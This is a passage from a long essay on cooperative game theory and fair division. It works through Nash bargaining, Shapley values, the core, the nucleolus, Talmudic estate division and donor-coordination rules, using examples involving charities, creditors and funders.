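- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same.
- Changing the zero point or the unit of one party's scale doesn't change which agreement is chosen.
- If some other possible agreements are ruled out, and the disagreement point stays where it was, the choice stays the same.

Only one rule satisfies all four. Among the agreements that leave neither party worse off than disagreement, it picks the one with the largest product of gains,

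(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' payoffs.

Multiplying the gains removes the need for a common unit. If the donor doubles every number on his scale, every product doubles too, so the same agreement still ranks first. Adding the gains does not have this property, as F and A found when they tried to combine their lists.

In Sempere's case, suppose X million goes to SCI and the rest to GiveDirectly. The evaluator's payoff is 1 − X/2 and the donor's is 1 + X. If they don't agree, the evaluator gets 0.1 and the donor gets 0.2.

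| Amount to SCI | Evaluator's gain | Donor's gain | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| $250,000 | 0.775 | 1.05 | 0.81 |
| $500,000 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 0.845 |
| $750,000 | 0.525 | 1.55 | 0.81 |
| $1 million | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.72 |

The product is largest when SCI gets exactly half the money. The donor gains twice as much as the evaluator according to these numbers, but that comparison is meaningless because either side could have measured its gains on a different scale.

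The result does depend on what happens if the two don't agree. Suppose the donor thinks the charity he would choose alone is as good as GiveDirectly, and the evaluator still values it at 0.1. The donor then has less to lose without an agreement, so SCI gets $900,000. If his alternative is to give the whole million to SCI himself, he has nothing to gain from bargaining and SCI gets all of it.

GiveWell's real donor was close to this last position. He had already read GiveWell's analysis and could have given to SCI without telling anyone. The disagreement point in Sempere's appendix instead represents what an ill-informed donor might have done if GiveWell didn't exist, which Sempere admits nobody can observe. One could argue for either starting point. The first reflects what the donor can do now, and the second gives GiveWell some credit for research that he has already used. Nash's four conditions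 don't determine which to choose.

So two parties can use Nash's solution without agreeing on the value of anything, provided they agree on what will happen if they don't reach a deal. This partly answers jh. But if each party can choose what to do after a breakdown, each has a reason to choose something that hurts the other, as with variable threats.

The symmetry condition is also open to question. In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman criticised the idea that Good Ventures, a large foundation that follows GiveWell's recommendations, should split the funding of top charities with smaller donors. He thought it needlessly adversarial to plan for other donors to withdraw before any had done so, and said that a fair share should take account of how much bigger Good Ventures was. Nash's rule would ignore this difference unless it affected the possible agreements or the disagreement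 point. Unequal bargaining weights could account for it, but the parties would have to agree on the weights.

### Shapley's λ-transfer value

Nash's solution can be extended to more than two people, but it then depends only on what happens if everyone agrees and what happens if anyone refuses, not on what smaller groups could do. In 1969, Shapley proposed a way to take these smaller groups into account.

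Without transferable utility, a single number can't describe what a coalition S can do. It needs a set, V(S), of all the combinations of payoffs that its members could reach. If the members can pay each other one for one, V(S) is simply every combination that adds up to v(S) or less. Shapley's method turns the general case into this simple one, with the help of imaginary payments:

1. Choose a positive weight, λᵢ, for each player and multiply that player's payoffs by it.
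2. Pretend that players can pass these weighted payoffs to each other one for one. The worth of each coalition is then the largest weighted total it can reach.
3. Calculate the Shapley values from these worths.
4. Divide each player's share by λᵢ to return to the original scale.
5. Keep the result only if the players could reach it without any payments. If they couldn't, try other weights.

A result that passes the last step is a λ-transfer value. For the evaluator and the donor, we can start by giving each a weight of 1. Their largest total is then 2.5, which they reach by giving everything to SCI. Separately, the evaluator could secure 0.1 and the donor 0.2, so cooperation gains them 2.2. Splitting that gain equally would give the evaluator 1.2 and the donor 1.3. But the best use of the donor's money is worth only 1 to the evaluator, and the donor has no way to make up the difference, so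 these weights don't produce a λ-transfer value.

Doubling the evaluator's weight makes the weighted total 3 however the two divide the million between SCI and GiveDirectly, because each dollar moved to SCI lowers the evaluator's unweighted payoff by half as much as it raises the donor's. Without an agreement, each would have a weighted payoff of 0.2. They gain 2.6 by cooperating, and splitting that gain equally brings each of them to 1.5. On the original scales, that is 0.75 for the evaluator and 1.5 for the donor, which they can reach by giving half the money to SCI. The λ-transfer value is therefore the same as Nash's solution, as it always is for two players.

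The weights in this method come from the trade-offs available, not from opinions about whose values matter more. The evaluator's weight is double because of the trade-off that the two charities offer, and if the evaluator changed its scale, its weight would change to offset this. Aumann (1985), in *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, derived Shapley's method from axioms that combine those of the ordinary Shapley value with those of Nash's solution, and the axioms don't mention weights.

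Other extensions treat the smaller coalitions more realistically. Harsanyi's 1963 solution uses one set of weights for all coalitions, like Shapley's, but requires the members of every coalition to divide their gains in a way they could achieve without payments. Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen's value gives each coalition its own weights, based on the trade-offs available to it. Hart and Mas-Colell (1996) found a bargaining procedure that leads to the Shapley value when players can pay each other, to Nash's solution when everyone has to agree, and to Maschler and Owen's value in general.

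### Roth's three players

Because the payments are imaginary, the λ-transfer value can reward a player for offers they couldn't really make. Roth (1980), in *Values for Games without Sidepayments*, argued that this leads to results that rational players would not accept. In his example, each of three players gets nothing alone. Players 1 and 2 can get 1/2 each by working together. Either of them can work with player 3 instead, but player 3 then gets most of the benefit, say 3/4, and the other player gets 1/4. All three together can only choose one of these pairs or draw lots between them.

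If every player has a weight of 1, each pair is worth 1 in total, and so are all three players together. With payments allowed, this would be the earlier game in which any two players could take the whole prize, so the Shapley value gives each player 1/3. The players can achieve this division without payments by drawing lots, with a 5/9 chance that players 1 and 2 work together and a 2/9 chance of each of the other pairs. Player 1, for example, gets 5/9 × 1/2 + 2/9 × 1/4 = 1/3. The equal division therefore passes the final step and is a λ-transfer value.

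But players 1 and 2 can get 1/2 each without player 3's agreement, and both prefer that to any other outcome, including the lottery. Player 3 can tempt player 1 away by handing over part of the 3/4 only in the imaginary version, because the real one doesn't allow transfers.

Aumann (1985), in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, defended the λ-transfer value against this example. The case for giving player 3 a substantial share is that players 1 and 2 can't rely on each other. If player 1 turns down player 3, player 3 can go to player 2, and if player 2 accepts, player 1 gets nothing. Player 1 may therefore prefer to take the 1/4, and player 2 faces the same risk.

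Roth stood by his objection in a reply, *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value* (1986), and Aumann answered with a rejoinder in the same issue. Players 1 and 2 seem to have little reason to worry that the other will accept an offer from player 3 if they can talk first. Each knows that the other also does best by refusing player 3, and in a cooperative game they can sign an agreement before player 3 makes any offers.

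Whether player 1 should accept player 3's offer also depends on its size. Player 1 should take 1/4 only if there is less than an even chance of getting 1/2 with player 2. If the offer were only 1/100, player 1 should accept only if that chance were below 2%. The λ-transfer value is 1/3 each in both cases. It also differs from the average payoffs if the three pairs were equally likely to form, which with the figures above would be 1/4 each for players 1 and 2 and 1/2 for player 3. The defence works best when player 3's partner gets nearly 1/2, because the three pairs then differ little. In other cases, Roth seems to be right.

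Harsanyi (1980), in *Comments on Roth's Paper, "Values for Games without Side Payments"*, replied that cooperative solutions often run into similar difficulties, and that the best way to avoid them is to model the bargaining itself. His own solution handles Roth's example better than Shapley's does. Hart, in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, worked out Harsanyi's solution for Roth's example and a related one by Wayne Shafer, and reported that the difficulties disappear. With the figures used here, Harsanyi's solution gives 5/12 each to players 1 and 2 and 1/6 to player 3. By Roth's argument player 3 should get nothing, but this share shrinks towards zero as player 3 has less to offer a partner.

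The example shows why it is risky to assume that people with different values can always compensate each other. A group might look powerful because the project it favours produces a great deal of value by the group's own standards. But if it can't use any of that value to win over the others, they have little reason to include it.

### Moral trade

People with different values can make deals that both sides think improve the world, which Ord calls moral trade. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering of farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they think is worth much more.

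Direct opponents can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun-control bill, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. They agree to send both sums to Oxfam instead. Suppose each of them values a dollar to their own campaign at 1, a dollar to the other's at −1 and a dollar to Oxfam at ½. The campaign gifts would have cancelled out, leaving each of them with 0, whereas the $2,000 to Oxfam gives each of them 1,000.

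The deal can still be worthwhile if Rebecca and Christopher disagree about some of the facts. Suppose each believes that their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Each then thinks that the two planned gifts together have the same effect as giving $500 to their own side. They should still trade if they think that a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign. In 2012, a website called Repledge planned to match opposing political donations and send the matched money to charity. It closed before any trades took place, and Ord presumes that this was because of unresolved questions about election law.

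Both sides would often accept any of several deals. Ord measures each party's "moral surplus" from the default, which is what would happen without a trade, and leaves the choice among acceptable deals to bargaining theory. Nash's solution is one way to make that choice, with Ord's default as the disagreement point.

Ord imagines two people who could achieve much more on a Sunday afternoon by working together on one of their projects, but each would rather work alone than help with the other's, so there seems to be no deal that both would accept. If the chance will come up again, they can take turns. If it won't, they can toss a coin or use a lottery with unequal chances, and both may prefer that to working alone. Alternatively, the person whose project they choose can redirect some charitable donations to a cause the other prefers. This is a partial substitute for money, because it works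 only while that person has donations left to redirect, and what they give up may be quite different from what the other gains.

Victoria can check that Paul has given up meat, but she can't check whether he would have done so without the deal. Ord calls this the problem of counterfactual trust, and he thinks contracts can do nothing about it. He suggests keeping deals short and making them with friends or people of known character.

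An agent who is mistaken about the default can accept a deal that leaves them worse off. Suppose Rebecca meant to give her $1,000 to Oxfam all along and only pretended she would fund the campaign against the bill. Without the deal, Christopher would have got 1,000 from his own gift to the campaign for the bill and 500 from her gift to Oxfam, a total of 1,500. The deal leaves him with 1,000, so he has lost 500 but thinks he has gained 1,000. Rebecca goes from −500 to 1,000.

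People might also change the default on purpose. Ord gives the example of someone who doesn't think animals matter and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. This is like Diffractor's Bob acquiring a new way to harm Alice, except that the meat-eater may lose nothing by carrying out his threat. Ord expects this to reduce the benefits of moral trade without making it harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they came to believe that their offers made things worse. But a vegetarian who pays 20 people to give up meat may never find out how many of them started eating it because of the payments.

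The two parties to a trade also don't have to consider anyone else's values. Ord accepts that a trade may make the world worse according to people who took no part in it, though he thinks this is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views trade. Rebecca and Christopher would both see sending their money to Oxfam as an improvement, but someone who thinks foreign aid does harm would see it as a loss.

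## Stability conditions and rules for conflicting claims

People with opposed goals often can't agree on who contributed what, so a rule that rewards contributions gives them another thing to argue about. They could instead ask which divisions would keep anyone from leaving, or what each person is already entitled to.

### The core and the glove market

A division is in the core if no coalition could make all its members better off by leaving. When players can pay each other, this means that the shares add up to v(N) and that the members of every coalition S together get at least v(S).

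Suppose Lena owns a left glove, while Rob and Rita own a right glove each. A pair is worth 1 and a single glove is worth nothing. Lena and Rob can make 1 without Rita, so in the core they get at least 1 between them, which leaves nothing for Rita. The same argument for Lena and Rita leaves nothing for Rob, so the only division in the core gives Lena 1 and the others 0.

The Shapley value is 2/3 for Lena and 1/6 each for Rob and Rita. Lena adds 1 unless she arrives first. Rob adds 1 only if he arrives after Lena and before Rita, which happens in one order out of six. The shareholders with 50, 49 and 1 votes had the same Shapley values. But this division isn't stable. Lena and Rita get 5/6 between them, so they could drop Rob and have another 1/6 to share.

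In the core, nobody can get more than their counterfactual impact, because the others must get at least what they could make without that person. Lena's counterfactual impact is 1 and the other two have none, so here each person gets exactly their counterfactual impact in the core.

The core can be harsh. If 100 people each own one left glove and 101 each own one right glove, the core gives each left-glove owner 1 and each right-glove owner nothing. If two right-glove owners then lose their gloves, the remaining right-glove owners get everything. The Shapley values are about 0.54 for each left-glove owner and 0.46 for each right-glove owner, and they roughly swap after the loss.

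Rob and Rita could protect themselves by agreeing to sell only together, since Lena would then have to bargain with both of them. The core does not account for this, because the two of them together can make nothing without Lena.

The core needs less agreement than the Shapley value. Players don't have to share values or a common unit, since each member of a coalition compares leaving with staying only by their own standards. In Roth's three-player game, the only core outcome is the one he defended, in which players 1 and 2 get 1/2 each and player 3 gets nothing.

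The players need to know what a coalition would get if it left, which depends on how the outsiders would respond. If we use guaranteed worth in Ruth and Colin's game, Colin gets nothing by leaving, so the core allows Ruth to take all 4, even if she would lose a million by spiting him.

### When no division is stable

In the earlier game with a prize of 90, any two of the players X, Y and Z could take the whole prize. Game theorists call this a majority game, and its core is empty because each pair would need to receive at least 90. Adding up the three pairs' shares counts each player twice, so twice the total would have to be at least 270. The total would therefore have to be at least 135, but the prize is only 90.

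Olga Bondareva and Shapley independently showed in the 1960s that a calculation like this one always determines whether the core is empty. In such a calculation, each player has one day to divide among coalitions, and a coalition that meets for half a day produces half its worth. The core is empty exactly when some timetable produces more than v(N). X, Y and Z can each spend half a day in each of their two pairs, so the three pairs produce 45 each, or 135 in total.

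The core is least useful in constant-sum games, where interests conflict most. In these games, the worths of a coalition and its outsiders add up to v(N), so a core division must give every coalition exactly its worth. This is possible only if each coalition's worth is the sum of what its members can guarantee alone, in which case nobody gains by joining a coalition. In every other constant-sum game, the core is empty.

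In other games the core allows too many divisions to settle conflicting claims. Team A can get at most 60 from its work with the funder F and team B, and B can get at most 30, since those are their counterfactual impacts. Any division of the 90 within these limits is in the core if nobody's share is negative, so F could get anything from 0 to 90.

### Convex games

The Shapley value gives 45 to F, 30 to A and 15 to B, which is one of those core divisions. In 1971, Shapley proved that his value is in the core of every convex game. In a convex game, a player adds at least as much to a coalition as to any smaller coalition inside it.

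The proof takes three steps.

1. Fix an order of arrival and pay each player what they add in that order.
2. Take any coalition S. When a member of S arrives, the players already there include all the members of S who came earlier, and perhaps some outsiders. By convexity, the new arrival adds at least as much as if only the earlier members of S were there. The payments to S therefore add up to at least v(S), so this division is in the core.
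3. The Shapley value is the average of these divisions over all orders. If S gets at least v(S) in every order, it also does so on average.

The glove market isn't convex, because Rob adds 1 when he joins Lena but nothing when he joins Lena and Rita. In general, the Shapley value is most likely to be stable when players complement each other. When they can replace each other, as the three vaccine teams can, it may give a share to players the others would rather exclude.

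Outside convex games, stability can also conflict with Young's monotonicity condition, under which nobody loses by adding more. In 1985, Young published an example with five players in which no core division can meet this condition:

- players 3 and 5 are worth 3 together, and so are players 1, 2 and 3
- players 1, 3 and 4 are worth 9, and so are players 2, 4 and 5
- players 1, 2, 4 and 5 are worth 9
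- all five are worth 11, and no other coalition matters

The only core division is 0, 1, 2, 7 and 1. Now suppose the grand coalition and the coalition of players 1, 2, 4 and 5 both become worth 12. The only core division is then 3, 0, 0, 6 and 3. Players 2 and 4 each lose 1, although the only change is that two coalitions they belong to have become more productive.

### The nucleolus

The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, always selects exactly one division. It is based on each coalition's complaint, which is the coalition's worth minus what its members get. A coalition with a positive complaint could do better by leaving. The nucleolus makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on until only one division is left.

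If the core isn't empty, the nucleolus is in it, because a core division leaves no coalition with a positive complaint. The nucleolus gives Lena 1 in the glove market and each player 30 in the majority game. In the majority game, every pair then has a complaint of 90 − 60 = 30, and any unequal split would give some pair a larger one.

For F, A and B, let b be B's share. B can make nothing alone, so B's complaint is −b. F and A can make 60 together and get 90 − b, so their complaint is b − 30. The larger of these two complaints is smallest when they are equal, at b = 15. The same calculation gives A 30 and leaves 45 for F, so the nucleolus and the Shapley value agree.

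Complaints are comparable only if players have a common unit, and a complaint of 10 counts the same whether it comes from one person or fifty. The nucleolus also has the problem in Young's example, because the core contains only one division before the change and only one after it, and the nucleolus must be that division in each case.

### Claims on an estate

The core and the nucleolus still depend on what coalitions can do. They don't take into account whether Ruth owned the lawn she threatened not to water. Claims problems start from entitlements such as ownership. Several people have valid claims to something, and there isn't enough to satisfy them all. Dividing it doesn't require measuring contributions, and nobody can get more by making threats.

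Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, requires only that the awards add up to the estate and that each person receive at least zero and at most their claim. Many rules meet these requirements. The table applies five of them to three creditors with claims of 100, 200 and 300.

| Rule | Principle | Estate of 200 | Estate of 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
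| Proportional | Each gets the same fraction of their claim | 33⅓, 66⅔, 100 | 50, 100, 150 |
| Equal awards | Each gets the same amount, up to their claim | 66⅔, 66⅔, 66⅔ | 100, 100, 100 |
| Equal losses | Each loses the same amount, up to their claim | 0, 50, 150 | 0, 100, 200 |
| Random arrival | Pay in full in a random order until the money runs out, then average | 33⅓, 83⅓, 83⅓ | 50, 100, 150 |
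| Talmudic | Any two creditors split only what both of them claim | 50, 75, 75 | 50, 100, 150 |

The random arrival rule comes from Barry O'Neill's work on medieval inheritance puzzles. His 1980 discussion paper, *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud*, began the modern study of these problems and became a journal article in 1982. With an estate of 200, the six arrival orders give the following awards.

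| Order of payment | Claim of 100 | Claim of 200 | Claim of 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100, 200, 300 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100, 300, 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 200, 100, 300 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 200, 300, 100 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 300, 100, 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 300, 200, 100 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Average | 33⅓ | 83⅓ | 83⅓ |

This average is the Shapley value of a game in which a coalition's worth is what remains after everyone outside it is paid in full. With an estate of 200, the two larger creditors together are worth 100, all three are worth 200, and every other coalition is worth nothing. A creditor's marginal contribution to those who arrived earlier is what that creditor would collect if everyone still to come had collected first. This reverses the arrival order, and averaging over all orders gives the same result as averaging over their reverses.

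The game is convex, so the random arrival rule always gives a division in the core, meaning that no group of creditors gets less than what would be left after everyone else was paid in full.

### The contested garment

The Babylonian Talmud, a basis of Jewish law, divides estates of 100, 200 and 300 among the same three claims. It splits 100 equally, 200 into 50, 75 and 75, and 300 into 50, 100 and 150. The division of 300 looks proportional to the claims, but the division of 200 is neither equal nor proportional. Commentators puzzled over it for centuries, and one modern scholar suspected a copying error.

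Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, found that all three divisions are nucleoli of the game that O'Neill's rule also uses. The rabbis presumably didn't know about the nucleolus, so Aumann and Maschler looked for a principle they could have used, and found one in another passage of the Talmud. In that passage, two people hold a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half. The second person concedes half the garment, so only the other half is in dispute, and they split it equally. The first person gets ¾ and the second gets ¼.

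A division of an estate is consistent with this principle if every two creditors split their combined award as they would split a garment. Aumann and Maschler proved that exactly one division passes this test in every claims problem. With an estate of 200, it is 50, 75 and 75:

- The creditors with claims of 100 and 200 get 125 between them. The smaller creditor concedes 25, and they split the disputed 100 equally. They get 50 and 75.
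- The creditors with claims of 100 and 300 are in the same position, because the larger creditor again claims the whole 125.
- The creditors with claims of 200 and 300 get 150 between them. Each claims all of it, so each gets 75.

Random arrival fails this test. It gives the creditors with claims of 100 and 200 a combined 116⅔. The smaller creditor concedes 16⅔ of this and should get half of the remaining 100. That is 50, but random arrival awards only 33⅓. The two rules agree when there are two creditors, so they differ in how they extend that division to three.

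One can find the Talmudic division without checking every pair by imagining the estate paid out a little at a time. All the creditors share equally until the one with the smallest claim has received half of it. That creditor then waits while the others share equally until the one with the next smallest claim has received half of it, and so on. If the estate is 200, each creditor first gets 50, which uses 150, and the two with larger claims split the remaining 50.

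Once everyone has half their claim, the process reverses and shares losses, rather than awards, equally. *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors* describes a physical version by the political scientist Marek Kaminski, who designed connected glasses that divide a liquid in the right proportions.

The complaints show why this division is the nucleolus. The smallest creditor is worth nothing alone and gets 50, while the other two are worth 100 together and get 150, so each side gets 50 more than its worth. Raising the smallest creditor's share would worsen the pair's complaint, and lowering it would worsen the smallest creditor's own. Random arrival averages over orders without protecting whoever gains least, so the smallest creditor gets only 33⅓ more than their worth while the pair gets 66⅔ more.

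### Why the rules agree at 300

Three of the rules agree on an estate of 300 because it is exactly half the total debt. Thomson lists the proportional, random arrival and Talmudic rules as self-dual, meaning they divide losses the same way as awards. For example, an estate of 400 leaves a loss of 200, which the Talmudic rule divides into 50, 75 and 75, just as it would divide an estate of 200. When awards and losses both total 300, each creditor's award must equal their loss, so everyone gets half their claim. Equal awards and equal losses aren't self-dual, and they give different answers for an estate of 300.

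Aumann and Maschler suggest that half is also a psychological turning point. Someone who gets back less than half of a debt may write it off and be glad of whatever they recover, while someone who gets back more than half thinks about what is missing. The Talmudic rule never gives one creditor more than half of their claim and another less than half of theirs.

Another disagreement concerns claims larger than the estate. *On Bankruptcy Game Theoretic Interval Rules* (2013) restates a theorem by Curiel, Maschler and Tijs that a rule can come from O'Neill's game only if it ignores the part of any claim that exceeds the estate. With an estate of 200, both random arrival and the Talmudic rule therefore treat a claim of 300 as a claim of 200. The proportional rule counts the full 300, so no method of solving this game can produce it. A creditor who lent 300 may reasonably object to being treated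 like one who lent 200.

The surveys that Thomson reviews suggest that the division people prefer depends on the setting. People favoured something close to proportional division when the claimants were investors in a bankrupt firm, but more equal awards when the claimants were pensioners who couldn't all have what they had been promised. The claims and the estate could be identical in the two cases, so no rule that uses only these numbers can match both judgements.

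Random arrival also becomes hard to calculate with many creditors. *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games* (2025) proves that a decision problem about the rule's exact value is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every large case. The paper also adapts an algorithm for the Shapley–Shubik voting index that can help with the calculation. The Talmudic rule needs only the half-claims and simple arithmetic.

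All these rules need a list of valid claims. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) notes that the standard derivations take the claims as given. If the creditor owed 300 could pass for three people owed 100 each, the Talmudic rule would pay that creditor 120 from an estate of 200 (40 for each identity) instead of 75. The proportional rule would pay 100 either way.

The entitlements themselves are in dispute in the garment case, since the two people holding the garment can't both be right, whereas the creditors' claims in a bankruptcy are all valid. Some authorities therefore thought the garment case was irrelevant to bankruptcy. Aumann and Maschler saw no reason why an equal split of the disputed part shouldn't suit both cases, but an equal split rewards people for inventing claims if nobody checks them.

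### Threats that limit a bargain

People without agreed claims may have to bargain, and some of them may be able to leave together. Nash's bargaining solution leaves out what smaller coalitions could do. One could add each coalition's alternative to the disagreement point, or rule out agreements that would make a coalition leave.

Even with two people, the split can depend on whether an outside alternative is part of the disagreement point or only limits the bargain. Suppose they can share 100, and one of them could get 30 elsewhere. If the 30 is part of the disagreement point, that person gets 30 plus half of the remaining 70, which makes 65, and the other gets 35. If the alternative only limits the bargain, each gets 50, as they would if neither had an alternative, because someone with 50 has no reason to leave for 30. That split would change only if the alternative were worth more than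 50.

Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, derive a rule that treats coalitions' threats as limits on which agreements can be chosen. Among the agreements that no coalition would block, the rule chooses the one with the largest product of players' gains over their individual disagreement payoffs. They allow a single player's alternative to serve either as a limit or as the disagreement payoff from which gains are measured, but their axioms permit a larger coalition's alternative to serve only as a limit.

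Most of the axioms are versions of Nash's, but one is new. It applies when only two agreements are possible, no coalition would block either, and the rule selects the first. It requires that there be some way to scale up the players' payoffs in both agreements, without changing the threats, so that the rule still selects the first.

Subtracting threats can violate this axiom. For example, if the possible agreements are (3, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 4), and we subtract 1 from each of the first two players' payoffs to reflect a threat they could make together, both products are 4, so the rule selects both agreements. If every original payoff rises by 10%, the products become about 5.8 and 6.3, and the rule drops the first agreement. Without the subtraction, scaling up multiplies both products by the same factor, so it can't change their order. The axiom matters only when two agreements tie, but it is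 enough to exclude subtraction.

Ray and Vohra also require a coalition's threats to be realistic. If players 1 and 2 leave, they must bargain with each other, so they can threaten only the agreement they would reach, not every division they can imagine. Suppose three players can share 100, players 1 and 2 can make 80 without player 3, and every other coalition makes nothing.

| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
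| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | 46⅔ | 46⅔ | 6⅔ |
| Nucleolus | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Largest product within the core | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Ray and Vohra | 40 | 30 | 30 |

Players 1 and 2 would get 40 each if they left. Both have to agree to leave, so the group can keep them by giving just one of them 40. The product is then largest if the other two players split the remaining 60 equally. The rule allows either player 1 or player 2 to be the one who gets 40. If the pair could make only 60, they would get 30 each by leaving, so their threat would have no effect and the rule would give all three players 33⅓.

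Player 2 may not be satisfied with 30. He could offer 45 to player 1 for leaving with him and keep 35 for himself, which would be better for both. Ray and Vohra exclude this offer because the pair would split 80 equally if they bargained by the same rule as everyone else. Using the same rule for everyone is a fair requirement for a consistent theory, but player 2 could get around it by making a binding offer before they leave.

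Restricting threats in this way gives the rule an answer in more games. With transferable utility, the rule always gives at least one division if no coalition could make more by splitting up. In the majority game, where the core is empty, it allows any two players to take 45 each and leave the third with nothing. In the glove market, it gives Lena 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, because Lena would get half by leaving with either of them and the rule doesn't let her play them off against each other for more.

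Like Nash's solution, the rule doesn't need a common unit. It does require information about what each coalition could achieve, and it doesn't account for how leaving affects the remaining players.

### Donors with different causes

Donors can avoid arguing about contributions more simply, because each controls their own money. *Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two donors and four charities. The first donor has $900 and supports charities A, B and C. The second has $100 and supports C and D.

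| Method | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pool the money and divide it equally | $250 | $250 | $250 | $250 |
| Each donor splits their own money equally | $300 | $300 | $350 | $50 |
| Brandt and colleagues' rule | $300 | $300 | $300 | $100 |

Pooling sends $150 of the first donor's money to a charity she doesn't support. When the donors act separately, the second gives $50 to C, which already has $300, although D has no other donor. The rule requires him to give everything to D.

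The rule assumes that donors care about whichever of their charities has the least money, with adjustments if they value some charities more than others. It looks for an equilibrium, in which no donor could do better by moving their own money. In the example, the first donor's satisfaction is 300 and the second's is 100. Brandt and colleagues prove that there is always exactly one equilibrium, and that it maximises the product of the donors' satisfaction, with each donor's satisfaction raised to the power of their contribution. This is Nash's product with donors weighted by how much they give rather than by a judgement about whose values matter.

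The distribution is efficient, and no group of donors can gain by misreporting what they support. It doesn't require a central organiser, because if donors have a regular budget and keep spending it as suits them best after seeing what others gave, the overall proportions approach the same distribution.

These results depend on donors wanting balance. If the two donors cared only about the total going to charities they support, both would prefer to send the whole $1,000 to C. Brandt and colleagues cite a 2021 result that, with such preferences, no rule can always be efficient, prevent donors from gaining by misreporting their preferences, and give each donor at least one funded charity that they support. *Funding Public Projects* (2020) recommends maximising the Nash product anyway, because it gives donors a reason to contribute their money.

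Governments can respond to donations by cutting their own spending on whatever donors support. *Fiscal Commitment and the Additionality of Philanthropy* (2026) studies donors who back different services in a shared public budget. In its model, the government promises that each service will get at least its original funding plus a fixed share of any donation to it. Under this promise, a donor who values a service highly enough does best by giving the maximum, whatever the other donors give.

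None of this resolves a dispute between donors who think each other's charities do harm. In Brandt and colleagues' model, the lowest value a donor can place on a charity is zero. Suppose Rebecca and Christopher, who were going to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a campaign, report that they support their own side and Oxfam equally. The rule sends about $667 to each side and the same amount to Oxfam. The two campaign gifts still cancel out, so on their earlier valuations this distribution is worth about 333 to each of them, while giving everything to Oxfam would be worth 1,000.

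## How self-interested players bargain, report and behave under the rule

An arbitrator who knows every coalition's worth can announce the Shapley shares and enforce them. Self-interested players have no reason to care about Shapley's axioms, and each would like more than the value gives, but game theorists have found bargaining procedures that lead such players to exactly the Shapley shares. This work is part of the Nash program, which John Nash began in 1953 by showing that his own bargaining solution is the equilibrium of a game in which each player looks after their own interests.

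### Bidding for the right to propose

In *Bidding for the Surplus*, Perez-Castrillo and Wettstein designed a procedure in which players first compete for the right to propose a division.

1. Each player offers a sum of money to every other player. A player's net bid is the total they offer minus the total the others offer them.
2. The player with the highest net bid becomes the proposer and pays the sums they offered. If there is a tie, a draw decides.
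3. The proposer offers each of the others a further payment and keeps whatever remains of the grand coalition's worth.
4. If everyone accepts, the game ends. If anyone refuses, the proposer leaves with only what they can make alone, having already paid the bids, and the others start again at step 1.

The funder F and the teams A and B have Shapley values of 45, 30 and 15. If A is the proposer and F and B refuse its offer, they have only their own project, worth 30, and the same procedure would give them 15 each. They therefore accept 15 each, and A keeps 60 before counting the bids. By the same reasoning, F would keep 90 as proposer and B would keep 30. These amounts are the players' counterfactual impacts, which are larger than their Shapley values, so everyone wants to propose.

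In *The effect of choosing a proposer through a bidding procedure* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2022), each player's equilibrium bid to another is the amount by which the bidder's presence raises the other's Shapley value. A's presence raises F's value from 15 to 45, so A offers F 30. F's presence raises A's value from 0 to 30, so F also offers A 30. Any two players offer each other the same amount, by the principle of balanced contributions, so every net bid is zero and the draw picks the proposer.

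| Proposer | Pays in bids | Then offers | Keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F | 30 to A, 15 to B | nothing to either | 45 |
| A | 30 to F, nothing to B | 15 to F, 15 to B | 30 |
| B | 15 to F, nothing to A | 30 to F, 30 to A | 15 |

Whoever wins the draw, F ends up with 45, A with 30 and B with 15. A can't gain by changing its bids. If it offered F 31, it would become the proposer and end up with 29. If it offered F 29, F would become the proposer and pay A 30 anyway.

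Hart and Mas-Colell's 1996 procedure is simpler, because a random draw picks the proposer and nobody bids. In their general model, a proposer whose offer fails may get to stay in the game. If such a proposer always has to leave, F's proposal gives F all 90, A's gives 60 to A and 15 to each of the others, and B's gives everyone 30. The averages are again 45, 30 and 15, but A and B each have one chance in three of getting nothing, because F may be drawn as the proposer.

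### What the procedures assume

Players can reach these equilibria only under fairly strong conditions.

- They know every worth. A has to know that F and B would get 15 each without it. If B thinks that its project with F is worth 60, it will refuse 15 and hold out for 30.
- They can enforce agreements, including the agreement that a rejected proposer leaves. Once F and B have refused A's offer, the three could still gain another 60 by letting A back in. If F and B expected to do that, they would have less reason to accept 15.
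- Nobody gains by staying apart. A coalition and a single player must be worth at least as much together as they are separately. *Bidding for the surplus* includes a modified procedure for games without this property.

The procedures also take each coalition's worth as given, so they don't determine how threats should affect it. A proposer who has to leave gets a fixed amount, v({i}), and can't harm the others or be harmed by them. If each coalition's worth is defined as what it can guarantee itself, the bidding procedure leads to the Shapley value for those worths, with all the faults that value has in games where carrying out a threat also hurts the player who made it.

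### Two sisters who want different things

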